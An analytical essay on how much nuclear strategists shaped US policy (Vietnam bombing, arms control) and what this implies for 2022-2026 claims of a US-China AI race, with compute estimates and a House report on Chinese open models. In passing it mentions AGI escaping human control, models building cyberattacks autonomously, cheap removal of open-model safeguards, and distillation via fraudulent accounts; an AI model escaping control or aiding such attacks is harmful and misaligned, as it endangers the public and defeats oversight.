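The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson started from a position like Carol Cohn's. He was an anti-nuclear activist until he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear warheads. Gusterson recalled in MIT News that the man believed his work was "important and honorable". This impressed Gusterson so much that he moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the scientists. He told Guernica that he lived in three houses there over two years, went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams.

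Gusterson, in *Nuclear Rites*, found dark humour and disciplined emotions, much as Cohn had. But he had more chance than Cohn to hear what people believed outside work, and he found that many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. This suggests that joking about bombs may not keep a scientist from seeing their purpose, since he may have already thought about it and accepted it. Gusterson also thought that the scientists and the protesters resembled each other in surprising ways. The two studies are compatible, though, because Livermore's staff designed warheads and did not plan wars, and people can sincerely believe their work is moral and still avoid thinking about its victims.

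### Larkin and Musgrave

Colleen Larkin, a researcher on technology and international security, read Cohn's article in 2016 as a student at Wellesley, a women's college. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) admits that she took it partly as a dare to learn the defense intellectuals' language and beat the men at it. Years later she noticed that she was impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon, and recognised that theirs was the more normal reaction.

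Larkin's experience resembles Cohn's, but it is not an independent test, because Cohn had told her what to look for. It does suggest that being warned offers little protection. Larkin is kinder to the strategists than Cohn was. She points out that every field has its own language, that most people in this one want to reduce nuclear dangers, and that some compartmentalisation is probably necessary. She also describes the closest thing to a fistfight she ever saw among nuclear policy professionals, over the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear war. So people in the field could raise the subject, though the discussion was evidently heated. Larkin thinks it is still an open question whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

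Paul Musgrave, who teaches a course on nuclear weapons in Doha, writes in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* that the sterile language Cohn studied has given way to cruder official speech, in which presidents threaten on social media to end civilisations. He calls it "defense id", after Freud's name for the instinctive part of the mind. In January 2018 Trump boasted on Twitter that his nuclear button was bigger and more powerful than North Korean leader Kim Jong-un's. *'Cocked and Loaded'* (Cohn, 2020) connects this taunt to older habits of military speech.

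A president can evidently threaten nuclear war without euphemism, which is a problem for the idea that euphemism makes it possible to contemplate. Such a threat fits Cohn's argument about masculine contests much better. But if both clinical and crude speech count as evidence of men's drives, hidden in the first case and open in the second, it is hard to say what kind of speech would count against her argument.

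Musgrave also doubts that the language itself changes how people think. He thinks people want to belong to a powerful group, change in order to belong, and pick up its language as they go. "You transform, and then your language follows," he writes. He suspects that campaigners for abolishing nuclear weapons may behave the same way. We can't tell from Cohn's year which explanation is right, because she learned the vocabulary and joined the group at the same time. Researchers could partly separate the two by describing the same nuclear strike to some volunteers in plain words and to others in technical ones, then comparing how many in each group approved it. If the technical wording raised approval among people who had no group to join, the words would have at least some effect of their own.

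## The historians' dispute over how much the experts caused

Cohn suspected that officials used the strategists' language more to justify decisions than to make them. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick similarly argued that most of the strategists had little effect on what the government did, and at best gave leaders a rationale for policies the leaders had already chosen on political grounds. If he is right, the experts deserve less blame for Vietnam, and perhaps less credit for what went well.

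### Kuklick's argument

Kuklick follows three groups from 1945 to the mid-1970s: RAND's scientifically minded analysts, university scholars of foreign policy, and intellectuals who held high office. The officeholders include George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union; Walt Rostow; and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and then Secretary of State. Kuklick thinks Kissinger and a few others had real influence because they understood politics and power.

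The Origins review of Bruce Kuklick's *Blind Oracles* describes his evidence from the 1950s. President Eisenhower disliked abstract theory and gave RAND's work little weight, and the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a bigger budget. In another review of the book, Robert Heineman says RAND's influence waned between 1946 and 1961. He adds that the Korean War forced RAND's analysts to turn from nuclear strategy to conventional war, so in that case the theorists were following events.

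The American air raid after the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964 illustrates Kuklick's point. Schelling later called the raid "an expressive bit of repartee", as quoted in *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on Ellsberg's website. On Kuklick's view, Schelling supplied a theory for what President Johnson had already done for ordinary political reasons. Johnson, three months from an election, announced on television that violence against American forces required a "positive reply", and Congress immediately and overwhelmingly gave him authority to use force, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Political Interference, Strategic Incoherence, and Johnson's Escalation in Vietnam*.

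Naval officers also did more than any theorist to bring the crisis about. After a first attack on 2 August, Johnson sent the destroyer back on patrol with a second ship instead of bombing North Vietnam. According to the New York Review of Books, admirals in Honolulu then changed the route, keeping both ships for two days in a 45-mile stretch around an island that the South Vietnamese had just shelled. A second attack was reported on 4 August, but historians now think it never happened.

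Kuklick's thesis fits the 1960s less well, because he also argues that ideas did damage then. He says that Kennedy's advisers gave their own advice too much credit for ending the Cuban missile crisis, mistook the outcome for a victory of graduated escalation, and applied the same formula to Vietnam. He accuses McNamara of treating the war as "an applied social science experiment" and Rostow of forcing his theory of how poor countries modernize on Vietnam. Ideas that merely justified the war could not have done this damage. Kuklick could reply that McNamara and Rostow had power because they held office, but his thesis would then cover only outside advisers.

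### Friedman's reply

The historian Max Paul Friedman challenged Kuklick in 2008. He argued that the theorists had helped persuade presidents that small wars mattered and had then supplied a technique for fighting them.

The argument for small wars was roughly that once both superpowers could destroy each other, neither would dare to start a big war, so they would compete in smaller ones. If the United States gave up in one of these, its enemies and allies might conclude that it would give up elsewhere too. A country of little value in itself could therefore be worth defending to protect America's reputation. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a country's reputation for action is one of the few things worth fighting over. In *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (1982), Rosen said that Americans still thought about limited war largely with concepts that a small group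 of scholars and analysts had developed in the mid-1950s.

But presidents already believed that small wars mattered before these scholars wrote, though the scholars may have made the belief more respectable. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950, and in 1954 Eisenhower compared the countries of Southeast Asia to a row of dominoes. The political scientist Joshua Rovner points out that great powers have always fought over unimportant places to protect their reputations (Hymans, Long and colleagues, 2013, *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*). A quarrel over Epidamnus, a town far from both Athens and Sparta, helped to start the Peloponnesian War.

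Friedman's point about technique is stronger. Officials had to decide whether and how to bomb North Vietnam, and they could not work out from a president's political worries which targets to spare or when to pause.

### Declared strategy and actual policy

In *Beyond Deterrence*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the historian Francis Gavin calls Kuklick's critique of the strategists convincing. Gavin, who has worked through the declassified records of nuclear policy, argues that people have confused the history of nuclear thought with the history of nuclear policy. The strategists worked out what governments ought to do, and later writers used their theories to explain what governments had done. The mistake was easy to make because anyone could read the strategists' books while the government's papers were still secret.

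His best example is flexible response, which Kennedy's administration announced in place of massive retaliation. Under this strategy, the United States would meet a Soviet attack in Europe with conventional forces and use nuclear weapons only if those failed. Gavin found that Kennedy never committed himself to serious conventional fighting in defence of NATO, although the new strategy looked like a triumph for the civilian strategists who had argued against massive retaliation for years. Kennedy continued to rely on using nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces. One reason was that stationing troops in Europe sent dollars and gold abroad. War on the Rocks' *Must We Mean What We Say?* adds that President Nixon was recorded saying "Flexible response is baloney," and that the United States eventually reduced its conventional forces for Europe.

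Jacques Hymans, who introduced the H-Diplo discussion of Gavin's work, suggests that leaders let the theorists take a prominent part in debates over doctrine because the leaders did not think doctrine mattered much. Another contributor, Philip Zelikow, looks for influence in the armed services, the weapons laboratories and private firms. He considers accurate missiles with several separately aimed warheads the most destabilizing development of the late 1960s and 1970s. They came mainly from a small group of scientists and officers at organizations such as the Navy, the Air Force, the electronics company Raytheon and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Zelikow says that some developers were carried away by the possibilities of new gyroscopes.

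Robert Jervis, a political scientist in the same discussion, gives a more complicated account. Strategists disagreed about how to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Some thought deterrence required only a second-strike force and enough troops in Europe to make any war there dangerously large. Others wanted what Herman Kahn called "escalation dominance", the ability to match or defeat the Soviets at every level of violence. Most academics came to prefer the first approach, but officials preferred escalation dominance. Jervis thinks officials did so because they would have to decide what to do if war came, and could not bear to rely on having stronger nerves than the Soviets.

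So officials followed, or at least agreed with, a minority of the experts. The former RAND analyst James Schlesinger, who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, pushed the services to build more accurate weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. But officials could buy such weapons without trusting them. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed escalation dominance was achievable or safe.

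### Testing influence on the decision to bomb

Historians can test a claim that experts influenced a decision by checking whether the experts' idea came before the decision, whether officials used it in their papers, which alternatives officials rejected, and what leaders did in similar cases without such advice. The decision to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 is a useful case because the evidence is fairly good and both sides of the dispute rely on it.

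Schelling and other strategists had published their main ideas about bargaining and limited war by 1960, early enough to have influenced the decisions of 1965. The decisions made early that year matter most. In *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, the historian Fredrik Logevall writes that Johnson's options had narrowed drastically by July, when he decided to send many more troops. By then, the bombing and the first combat troops had put his own credibility, his party's and his country's at much greater risk. If the theory influenced the decision to bomb, it also had some indirect influence on the ground war.

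The documents are harder to interpret. McNaughton's planning papers and his friendship with Schelling connect the theory to the officials who designed the campaign, but not directly to Johnson. Officials sometimes borrow a theorist's words to support a plan they already have. They also take advice in conversations that leave no record, as McNaughton did with Schelling. Johnson's words are especially poor evidence. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015) quotes him in July 1965 saying he did not want "to be known as a War President". But the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* warns against using his recorded conversations to prove theories about his motives, because he often talked to persuade, to tease or to let off steam.

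We can learn more from the alternatives Johnson rejected, but only where theory and politics favored different choices. Both favored starting slowly, so his choice of a "slow squeeze" over heavier bombing is weak evidence that the theory influenced him. They differed over when to stop. According to Kaplan, Schelling said the bombing should last no more than three weeks. A president who followed that advice would have had to choose by the end of March between a much bigger war and an open failure. Johnson had strong political reasons to avoid that choice, and the bombing went on for more than three years. Schelling also wanted a demand that Hanoi could meet and a promise to stop that Hanoi could believe, but the government had neither. Officials used the parts of the theory that suited them, as Kuklick would expect.

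The comparisons also mostly support Kuklick, because presidents who fear a larger war evidently think of limits for themselves. Truman limited the Korean War by refusing to bomb China, before there was much theory of limited war to guide him. In August 1964, Johnson ordered a single, restricted raid within hours of a confused report, too quickly for any theorist to have designed it.

A comparison of Eisenhower with Kennedy and Johnson supports Friedman, though they faced very different situations. Eisenhower, who had little use for theorists, considered air strikes in 1954 to save the French army at Dien Bien Phu in northern Vietnam, but decided against them and stayed out of the war. Kennedy and Johnson employed many theorists and entered it. In 1954 the war was France's, the fighting in Korea had only just ended, and Britain would not join in. By 1965 the United States had supported South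 Vietnam for a decade, and South Vietnam was close to collapse.

Johnson's advisers may have persuaded him to bomb North Vietnam without using any theory. *How LBJ Was Deceived on Gulf of Tonkin* (Porter 2014), an opinion article, argues that Johnson resisted the bombing until late January 1965, when McNamara and McGeorge Bundy wrote to him that he would be responsible for an American humiliation if he stayed passive. Porter's broader account, in which officials deceived a reluctant president, is disputed. Even if it is true, it is evidence that two powerful men put political pressure on Johnson, which did not require bargaining theory.

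Bargaining theory probably affected how officials planned the bombing campaign and described it to one another. It may also have made them more hopeful that limited bombing would be enough. The evidence that Johnson would not have bombed North Vietnam without the theory is weak.

### Safer bases, locks and treaties

The experts' defenders credit them with making nuclear war less likely. This claim should meet the same standard of proof as the critics' charge over Vietnam. Defenders would be inconsistent if they said the strategists had too little influence to cause the bombing there but enough to bring about arms control.

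Wohlstetter's study of air bases is the best evidence that the experts had influence. His team gave specific advice before the decision, and the Air Force's leaders accepted it. General LeMay's objection strengthens the case because it shows that the advice wasn't simply what everyone wanted to hear. Still, the Air Force fits Kuklick's description quite well, since it adopted the measures that required more aircraft and resisted underground shelters. It might also have brought many bombers home anyway, because the B-52, which entered service in 1955, could fly much farther than the bombers it replaced. Wohlstetter probably hastened the change at a time when the bombers were exposed, but nobody can say by how many years.

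The experts share the credit for locks on nuclear weapons with members of Congress and engineers. In 1958 Fred Iklé of RAND led a study of the risk that an accident or an unauthorized person would set off a nuclear weapon. It recommended coded locks, among other safeguards. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and were alarmed at how little prevented allied crews from using American weapons. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory developed a lock, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. RAND's study came first, but the congressional visit and the working device were closer to the decision. The sequence supports Zelikow's view that laboratories and other institutions did much of the work. Iklé's study may have made a smaller but useful contribution by making officials more willing to listen.

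The political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes the most influence to the experts. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared beliefs about causes and effects, played a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Since no one had fought a nuclear war, the experts' theories and models shaped what leaders expected. Adler traces the two agreements the superpowers signed in 1972 back to the experts' ideas of 1960 and 1961. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two small missile defence sites, and an interim agreement, part of SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers.

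The ABM Treaty is the better evidence because its main idea is so odd. It limits defences, whereas most people would expect an arms agreement to limit the weapons that kill people and leave defences alone. The strategists argued that defences could make a first strike more tempting. Suppose one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's 1,000 missiles. The remaining 100 are enough to ruin the attacker, so it has good reason not to strike, but less if it can shoot those 100 down. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences, and Kosygin found the idea hard to accept. Five years later the Soviet government signed the treaty, agreeing in its preamble that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The idea preceded the treaty, appeared in its text, and was one that politicians were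 unlikely to think of themselves. Bargaining theory does less well on these tests in the case of Vietnam, where caution alone could explain the slow start.

But both governments had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, and the Soviets had reason to fear American technology. Austin Long says in the H-Diplo discussion that Nixon and Kissinger regretted the loss of American superiority and turned to arms control because the country was not prepared to pay to regain it. Public opposition may have mattered too. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, looks back on research into how protest movements affected arms control. A historian who examined only the protesters, or only the experts Adler describes, would miss any influence the other group had.

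American policy after the treaty is hard to reconcile with Adler's account. If American leaders had accepted the theory behind the treaty, they should have stopped trying to threaten Soviet missiles. Gavin writes that soon after signing it, they instead began a massive investment in weapons designed to threaten those missiles, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on speed, accuracy and stealth. He also argues that relations between the superpowers had begun to improve before arms control, which could not stop them from getting worse in the late 1970s. The experts seem to have influenced the terms of the agreement more than the governments' desire for one. This is close to the conclusion about Vietnam, though the evidence for the experts' influence is better here.

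A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, cites Adler's article to show that communities of experts can strongly influence powerful institutions. It compares the arms control experts with effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. People who hope to influence governments today and are encouraged by the treaties should also take seriously the possibility of doing harm, because influence over how a policy works can make it worse as well as better.

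### How a justification can do harm

Even if Kuklick is right that the experts mostly justified decisions, their justifications could still do harm by helping a policy survive criticism, win money from Congress, or continue after it had failed.

Publicizing only endorsements can make a policy look better tested than it is. Suppose an expert endorses a good policy 80 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time, and a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If officials ask one expert and he endorses the policy, the chance that it is good rises from 50 to 73 percent. Now suppose they ask five experts who judge independently, and publicize one endorsement if they get any. They will get at least one almost every time if the policy is good, but also 83 percent of the time if it is bad, so the endorsement should raise the chance only to about 55 percent. A senator who does not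 know about the other four experts will still put the chance at 73 percent.

The experts in this example are all honest, and the officials do the damage by choosing whom to quote. The Air Force did something similar if Kuklick is right that it used RAND's work when the findings supported a bigger budget and ignored it otherwise. During the Vietnam War, officials welcomed Leon Gouré's hopeful reports on air power but not his RAND colleagues' gloomier findings. An analyst is not responsible for every use officials make of his reports, but he can see which of his findings they repeat, and he can object when they quote him selectively.

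Hymans thinks the experts also chose arguments that suited their own views. He reads Gavin's work as showing that theories of deterrence were often rationalizations. In the 1970s one group of strategists defended nuclear parity and another wanted to regain superiority, and each group's political ideology influenced its position. A president on either side could therefore find a respected theory to support his policy.

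A justification can also silence objections. If an official admits he is bombing a country because he fears losing an election, anyone who thinks the campaign is cruel or pointless can tell him so. If he says instead that he is applying a theory of coercion, critics have to learn the theory, and may have to see secret evidence, before anyone takes them seriously, while his fear of losing the election goes undiscussed.

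This harm also needs proof, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident shows why it shouldn't be assumed. Congress authorized force within days because it believed North Vietnam had attacked American ships, and no strategist had to persuade it. Experts' arguments probably matter more when a policy is failing and its supporters have to justify continuing it, as supporters of the bombing had to by 1966.

Kuklick found that intellectuals went on justifying themselves after the war. Many of those most responsible for it blamed structural causes. McNamara expressed regret but attributed the tragedy to a lack of "social knowledge", a problem no one could have solved. However, Robert Johnson's group had given the government much of that knowledge in 1964, before the bombing campaign began.

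## Claims of an AI race and the missile gap comparison, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who works on AI risk, warned that the people most worried about it might repeat RAND's mistake and back a crash programme against a rival that had no such programme. American politicians have since regularly cited a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. Arbel and Tokson collect examples from both parties in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), and the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Researchers can check some of these claims against far better evidence than the missile estimators had.

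### Belfield's warning

Belfield feared a "sprint" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, before anyone knew how to make it safe. His model for a sprint was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, a share equal to about $84 billion in 2022. *Are you really in a race?* argued that experts on AI risk, who generally oppose racing, could still persuade themselves to race if they came to believe in an "AGI gap", in which an opponent had more than a 10 percent chance of building AGI first. Belfield thought the most likely case was an American project started out of fear of a Chinese one.

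Belfield's two main examples are the missile gap and the Manhattan Project. Physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the US government to build the bomb because they feared that Hitler would get it first. In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and its arms factories needed the raw materials. The Americans carried on, and Belfield thinks they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

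He draws three lessons. Experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint. They should look for signs such as top researchers who stop publishing, new computing sites and government spending. They should be careful when officials insist on secrecy, because a mistaken belief lasts longer if few people are allowed to see the evidence. They should not give up their power easily, since a sprint needs their support and their labour.

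Belfield illustrates secrecy with the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project physicist who learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. He was the only scientist to resign, and officials kept him from saying why by threatening to deport him. But one reader commented that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information. If so, secrecy explains less than Belfield suggested, and the scientists' investment in the project may explain more. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

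Another reader objected to the third lesson, arguing that the scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that they could have declined to join the advocates, or left. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument and kept working on the programme. This is a good example of experts not using their power, but not of a mistaken race, because the Soviet Union was also working on a hydrogen bomb.

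Eli Tyre, who writes about how people can reason better, took a different lesson from Ellsberg's memoir. RAND's analysts learned in 1961 that a basic belief behind their work was false, and most carried on as before. Tyre suggests that people working on AI safety prepare by asking now what they would do if one of their own basic beliefs proved wrong.

Tyre called the episode weak evidence, and he was right, because most of the analysts could not see the photographs that had changed the estimate. But he went too far when he wrote that the correction made nearly all of RAND's studies useless. Soviet bombers and submarines could still threaten American bases, and the Soviet missile force later grew. His advice is still sound, and would work better in writing. An analyst could have written in 1959 that he would reconsider the American build-up if the Soviets had fewer than 50 launchers in mid-1961.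 When the September estimate came in at 10 to 25, he would have had to change his mind or explain why not.

### Hindsight and chosen cases

Christian Ruhl, who was finishing a report on military uses of AI, thought Belfield's essay suffered from hindsight. The physicists of 1939 did not know what Hitler would decide, and Ruhl thought the danger that a murderous government would get nuclear weapons first justified the American project. He thought someone who is very uncertain about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes rather than assume that scepticism about the threat is the careful choice.

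Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the physicists were arguably right given what they knew, and he now called the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of 1957 to 1959 defensible. But he pointed out that neither build-up stopped when accurate information arrived, in 1944 and 1961. This concession leaves his argument stronger against continuing a sprint than against starting one.

Stefan Schubert objected that both of Belfield's main examples were false alarms. Belfield did mention cases in which a rival was underestimated, such as the American forecast that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they did not change the lessons he drew. Belfield conceded that he could not show how common mistaken sprints are. He had wanted to give readers a story to remember, so that at the right moment somebody would ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

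Two cases are enough for that purpose, but memorable examples can also mislead. Wohlstetter attributed the low forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s partly to embarrassment over the missile gap. A reader who remembers only Belfield's examples could similarly underestimate China.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a follow-up article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, takes a milder line. It accepts that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm. It also argues, citing the engineer Missy Cummings, that mistakes are more likely with AI because software is harder to verify than a missile. A government can therefore fake progress and frighten others into spending heavily to match it, as Khrushchev did even with missiles.

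### When a sprint is worth the danger

Ruhl's advice to weigh the outcomes can be written as a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sprinting, *B* the loss an American sprint would prevent if the rival is sprinting, and *D* the danger an American sprint adds either way. The United States should sprint only if *p* × *B* is greater than *D*. If *B* is 50 points and *D* is 10, *p* must be above 0.2.

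Ruhl was in effect saying that *B* can be enormous. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb counts as 500 points, any chance above 2 percent is enough. Belfield was saying that *D* can be large too. If a hastily built AGI might escape human control, *D* could be 40 against a *B* of 50, and the chance would have to exceed 80 percent. Two experts can therefore agree completely about what China is doing and still disagree about whether to sprint.

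The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of Belfield's first lesson. If *p* is 0.3, a government that sprints without checking whether its rival is sprinting gains 5 points on average (0.3 × 50 − 10). A government that checks first, and sprints only if its rival does, gains 12 (0.3 × 40). Checking is therefore worth 7 points, though it is worth less if it takes so long that the government can no longer catch up.

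The example so far assumes that the rival's decision does not depend on what the United States does. Suppose instead that the rival sees the American project as a threat, so its chance of sprinting is 30 percent if the United States holds back and 60 percent if the United States sprints. Suppose also that a rival sprint would do the United States 30 points of harm even if the United States were sprinting too. The American sprint still averts 15 points of expected loss (0.3 × 50), but it adds 9 by making a rival sprint more likely (0.3 × 30) and 10 through its own danger, so on average it does more harm than good.

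In general, the average gain is *p*₀*B* − (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*R* − *D*, where *p*₀ is the chance that the rival sprints if the United States does not, *p*₁ is the chance that the rival sprints if the United States does, and *R* is the harm that remains when both sprint. The table uses the same values for *B*, *R* and *D* throughout.

| Effect of an American sprint on the rival | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Average gain |
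|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | +5 |
| Provokes him | 0.3 | 0.6 | −4 |
| Discourages him | 0.3 | 0.1 | +11 |
| Little, as he will probably sprint anyway | 0.8 | 0.9 | +27 |

If the sprint raises the rival's chance by 0.3, as in the second row, *p*₀ has to be above 0.38 instead of 0.2. Officials can easily miss this because, once the rival has responded, they will see a 60 percent chance, multiply it by 50 and conclude that they were right to sprint. They should have used the 30 percent chance that applied before they started. The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s raises the same problem, since McNamara had told Kennedy that it would depend partly on American decisions.

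The law professors Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race already works this way. In their view, each country treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, which the other takes as proof. Supporters of a large American lead are thinking of the third row, where the rival decides he cannot catch up. The arithmetic cannot show which of them is right about China.

### Who is sprinting

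By Belfield's measure, the United States has already gone far beyond a sprint. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That is about 2 percent of GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share. The comparison is loose, because private companies are paying and many of the machines will serve customers. Even so, whether to slow down is now a more practical question than whether to start.

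No Chinese company spends on the scale of the largest American technology companies. According to Brookings, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

Chinese models are nonetheless close to American ones. Fortune (2026) reports Stanford University's comparison of Arena scores, which rate models by users' votes on their answers. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 percent. MeriTalk reports that models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025.

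Estimates of how many months the United States leads by vary more. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the lead at two or three months. The technology writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave six to nine months in November 2026. The lead may also have changed during the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as growing to nine months, from between three and six, as the US government and American companies moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of American models. These estimates differ by about the same proportion as the three forecasts of Soviet launchers in August 1960. But all these sources agree that the United States is ahead, which makes the situation more like the autumn of 1961 than 1957.

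### The House report on Chinese models

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of how these models are used in the United States. The chairmen found that American businesses, from startups to very large companies, were adopting the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

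The chairmen's most worrying evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The chairmen concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. But the lag in their own example was about five months, close to the old assumption.

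The chairmen have a better case about the danger itself. Users can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn. An American sprint would not prevent such attacks, so they add nothing to *B*, but they are a reason for better defences, which the chairmen also recommend.

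The chairmen also say that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 such accounts. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of the progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

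If the chairmen are right about copying, the argument for speed is weaker. A rival who learns from American models has better models to learn from each time the Americans improve them, so moving faster gives the United States only a short lead. Arbel and Tokson make this argument with an example from 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a similar model four months later.

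Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last. The United States and its allies have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical skill that a rival cannot copy from a paper. The American lead in AI chips partly depends on the same things.

### Counting chips from above

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the analysts identified the cooling units on the roofs and used them to calculate how much power the buildings could use. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for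 powerful AI chips. They judged three others to be running because the cooling fans had left coloured ghosts in the photographs, a sign that the fans were turning.

They estimated from Huawei's chip sales that these three buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 76 percent of the work of an H100, a standard Nvidia chip, so the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

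The analysts estimated Horinger's computing capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has about 3 to 12 percent of that site's capacity, so even a large error would leave the Chinese site far behind. They expect little change soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, once another building opens.

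Horinger is only one site, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But national estimates also show a large American lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of AI computing capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

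Epoch AI also checked how wrong its forecast for Huawei could be. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that China has trouble making. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI tested its forecast much more harshly than RAND's analysts tested their missile figures, and outsiders can examine the test.

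The test covers only Huawei's own production. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. Satellite photographs of data centres abroad cannot show who is renting them. The new American restrictions may stop much of the growth in rented capacity.

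China could still build a leading model despite its shortage of chips. RAND points out that American companies use only a fraction of their computing capacity to train their best models. A country with a seventh of the American total could concentrate its chips on training one such model. It would have more trouble running the finished model for millions of users or trying as many new ideas at once.

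### What China wants

In 2017 the Chinese government said that its AI industry should be world-leading by 2030, according to Futurism. A country could reach that goal without racing to build AGI. JPMorganChase says that American companies are betting on the most capable models, while China is betting on getting cheap, good-enough ones into factories and products and selling them abroad. The House chairmen also see China emphasizing adoption, but they consider it a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

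Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, concludes that the United States and China are not in the same race. He compares the United States to a hunter chasing a stag that it can catch only with help, and China to a hunter catching hares. He assumes that no country can build AGI alone, but he needs to prove this, because people who believe in the race think one country can.

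China's behaviour gives him better evidence. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government made its companies ask permission to buy it, and American officials suggested that none had been sold. A government in an all-out sprint would presumably take every good chip it could get. Ellsberg drew much the same conclusion from the Soviets' small number of missiles. But the Soviets were waiting for a better missile and later built more than a thousand, and China may be waiting for better chips of its own.

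Readers of the missile estimates confused what the Soviets could build with what they would build. Some of the strongest arguments for an AI race also depend on what China could do. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness that China's rulers would have "a clear path to being competitive" if they grasped the importance of AGI. That is a reason to watch for a Chinese sprint, but the condition implies that one had not yet begun.

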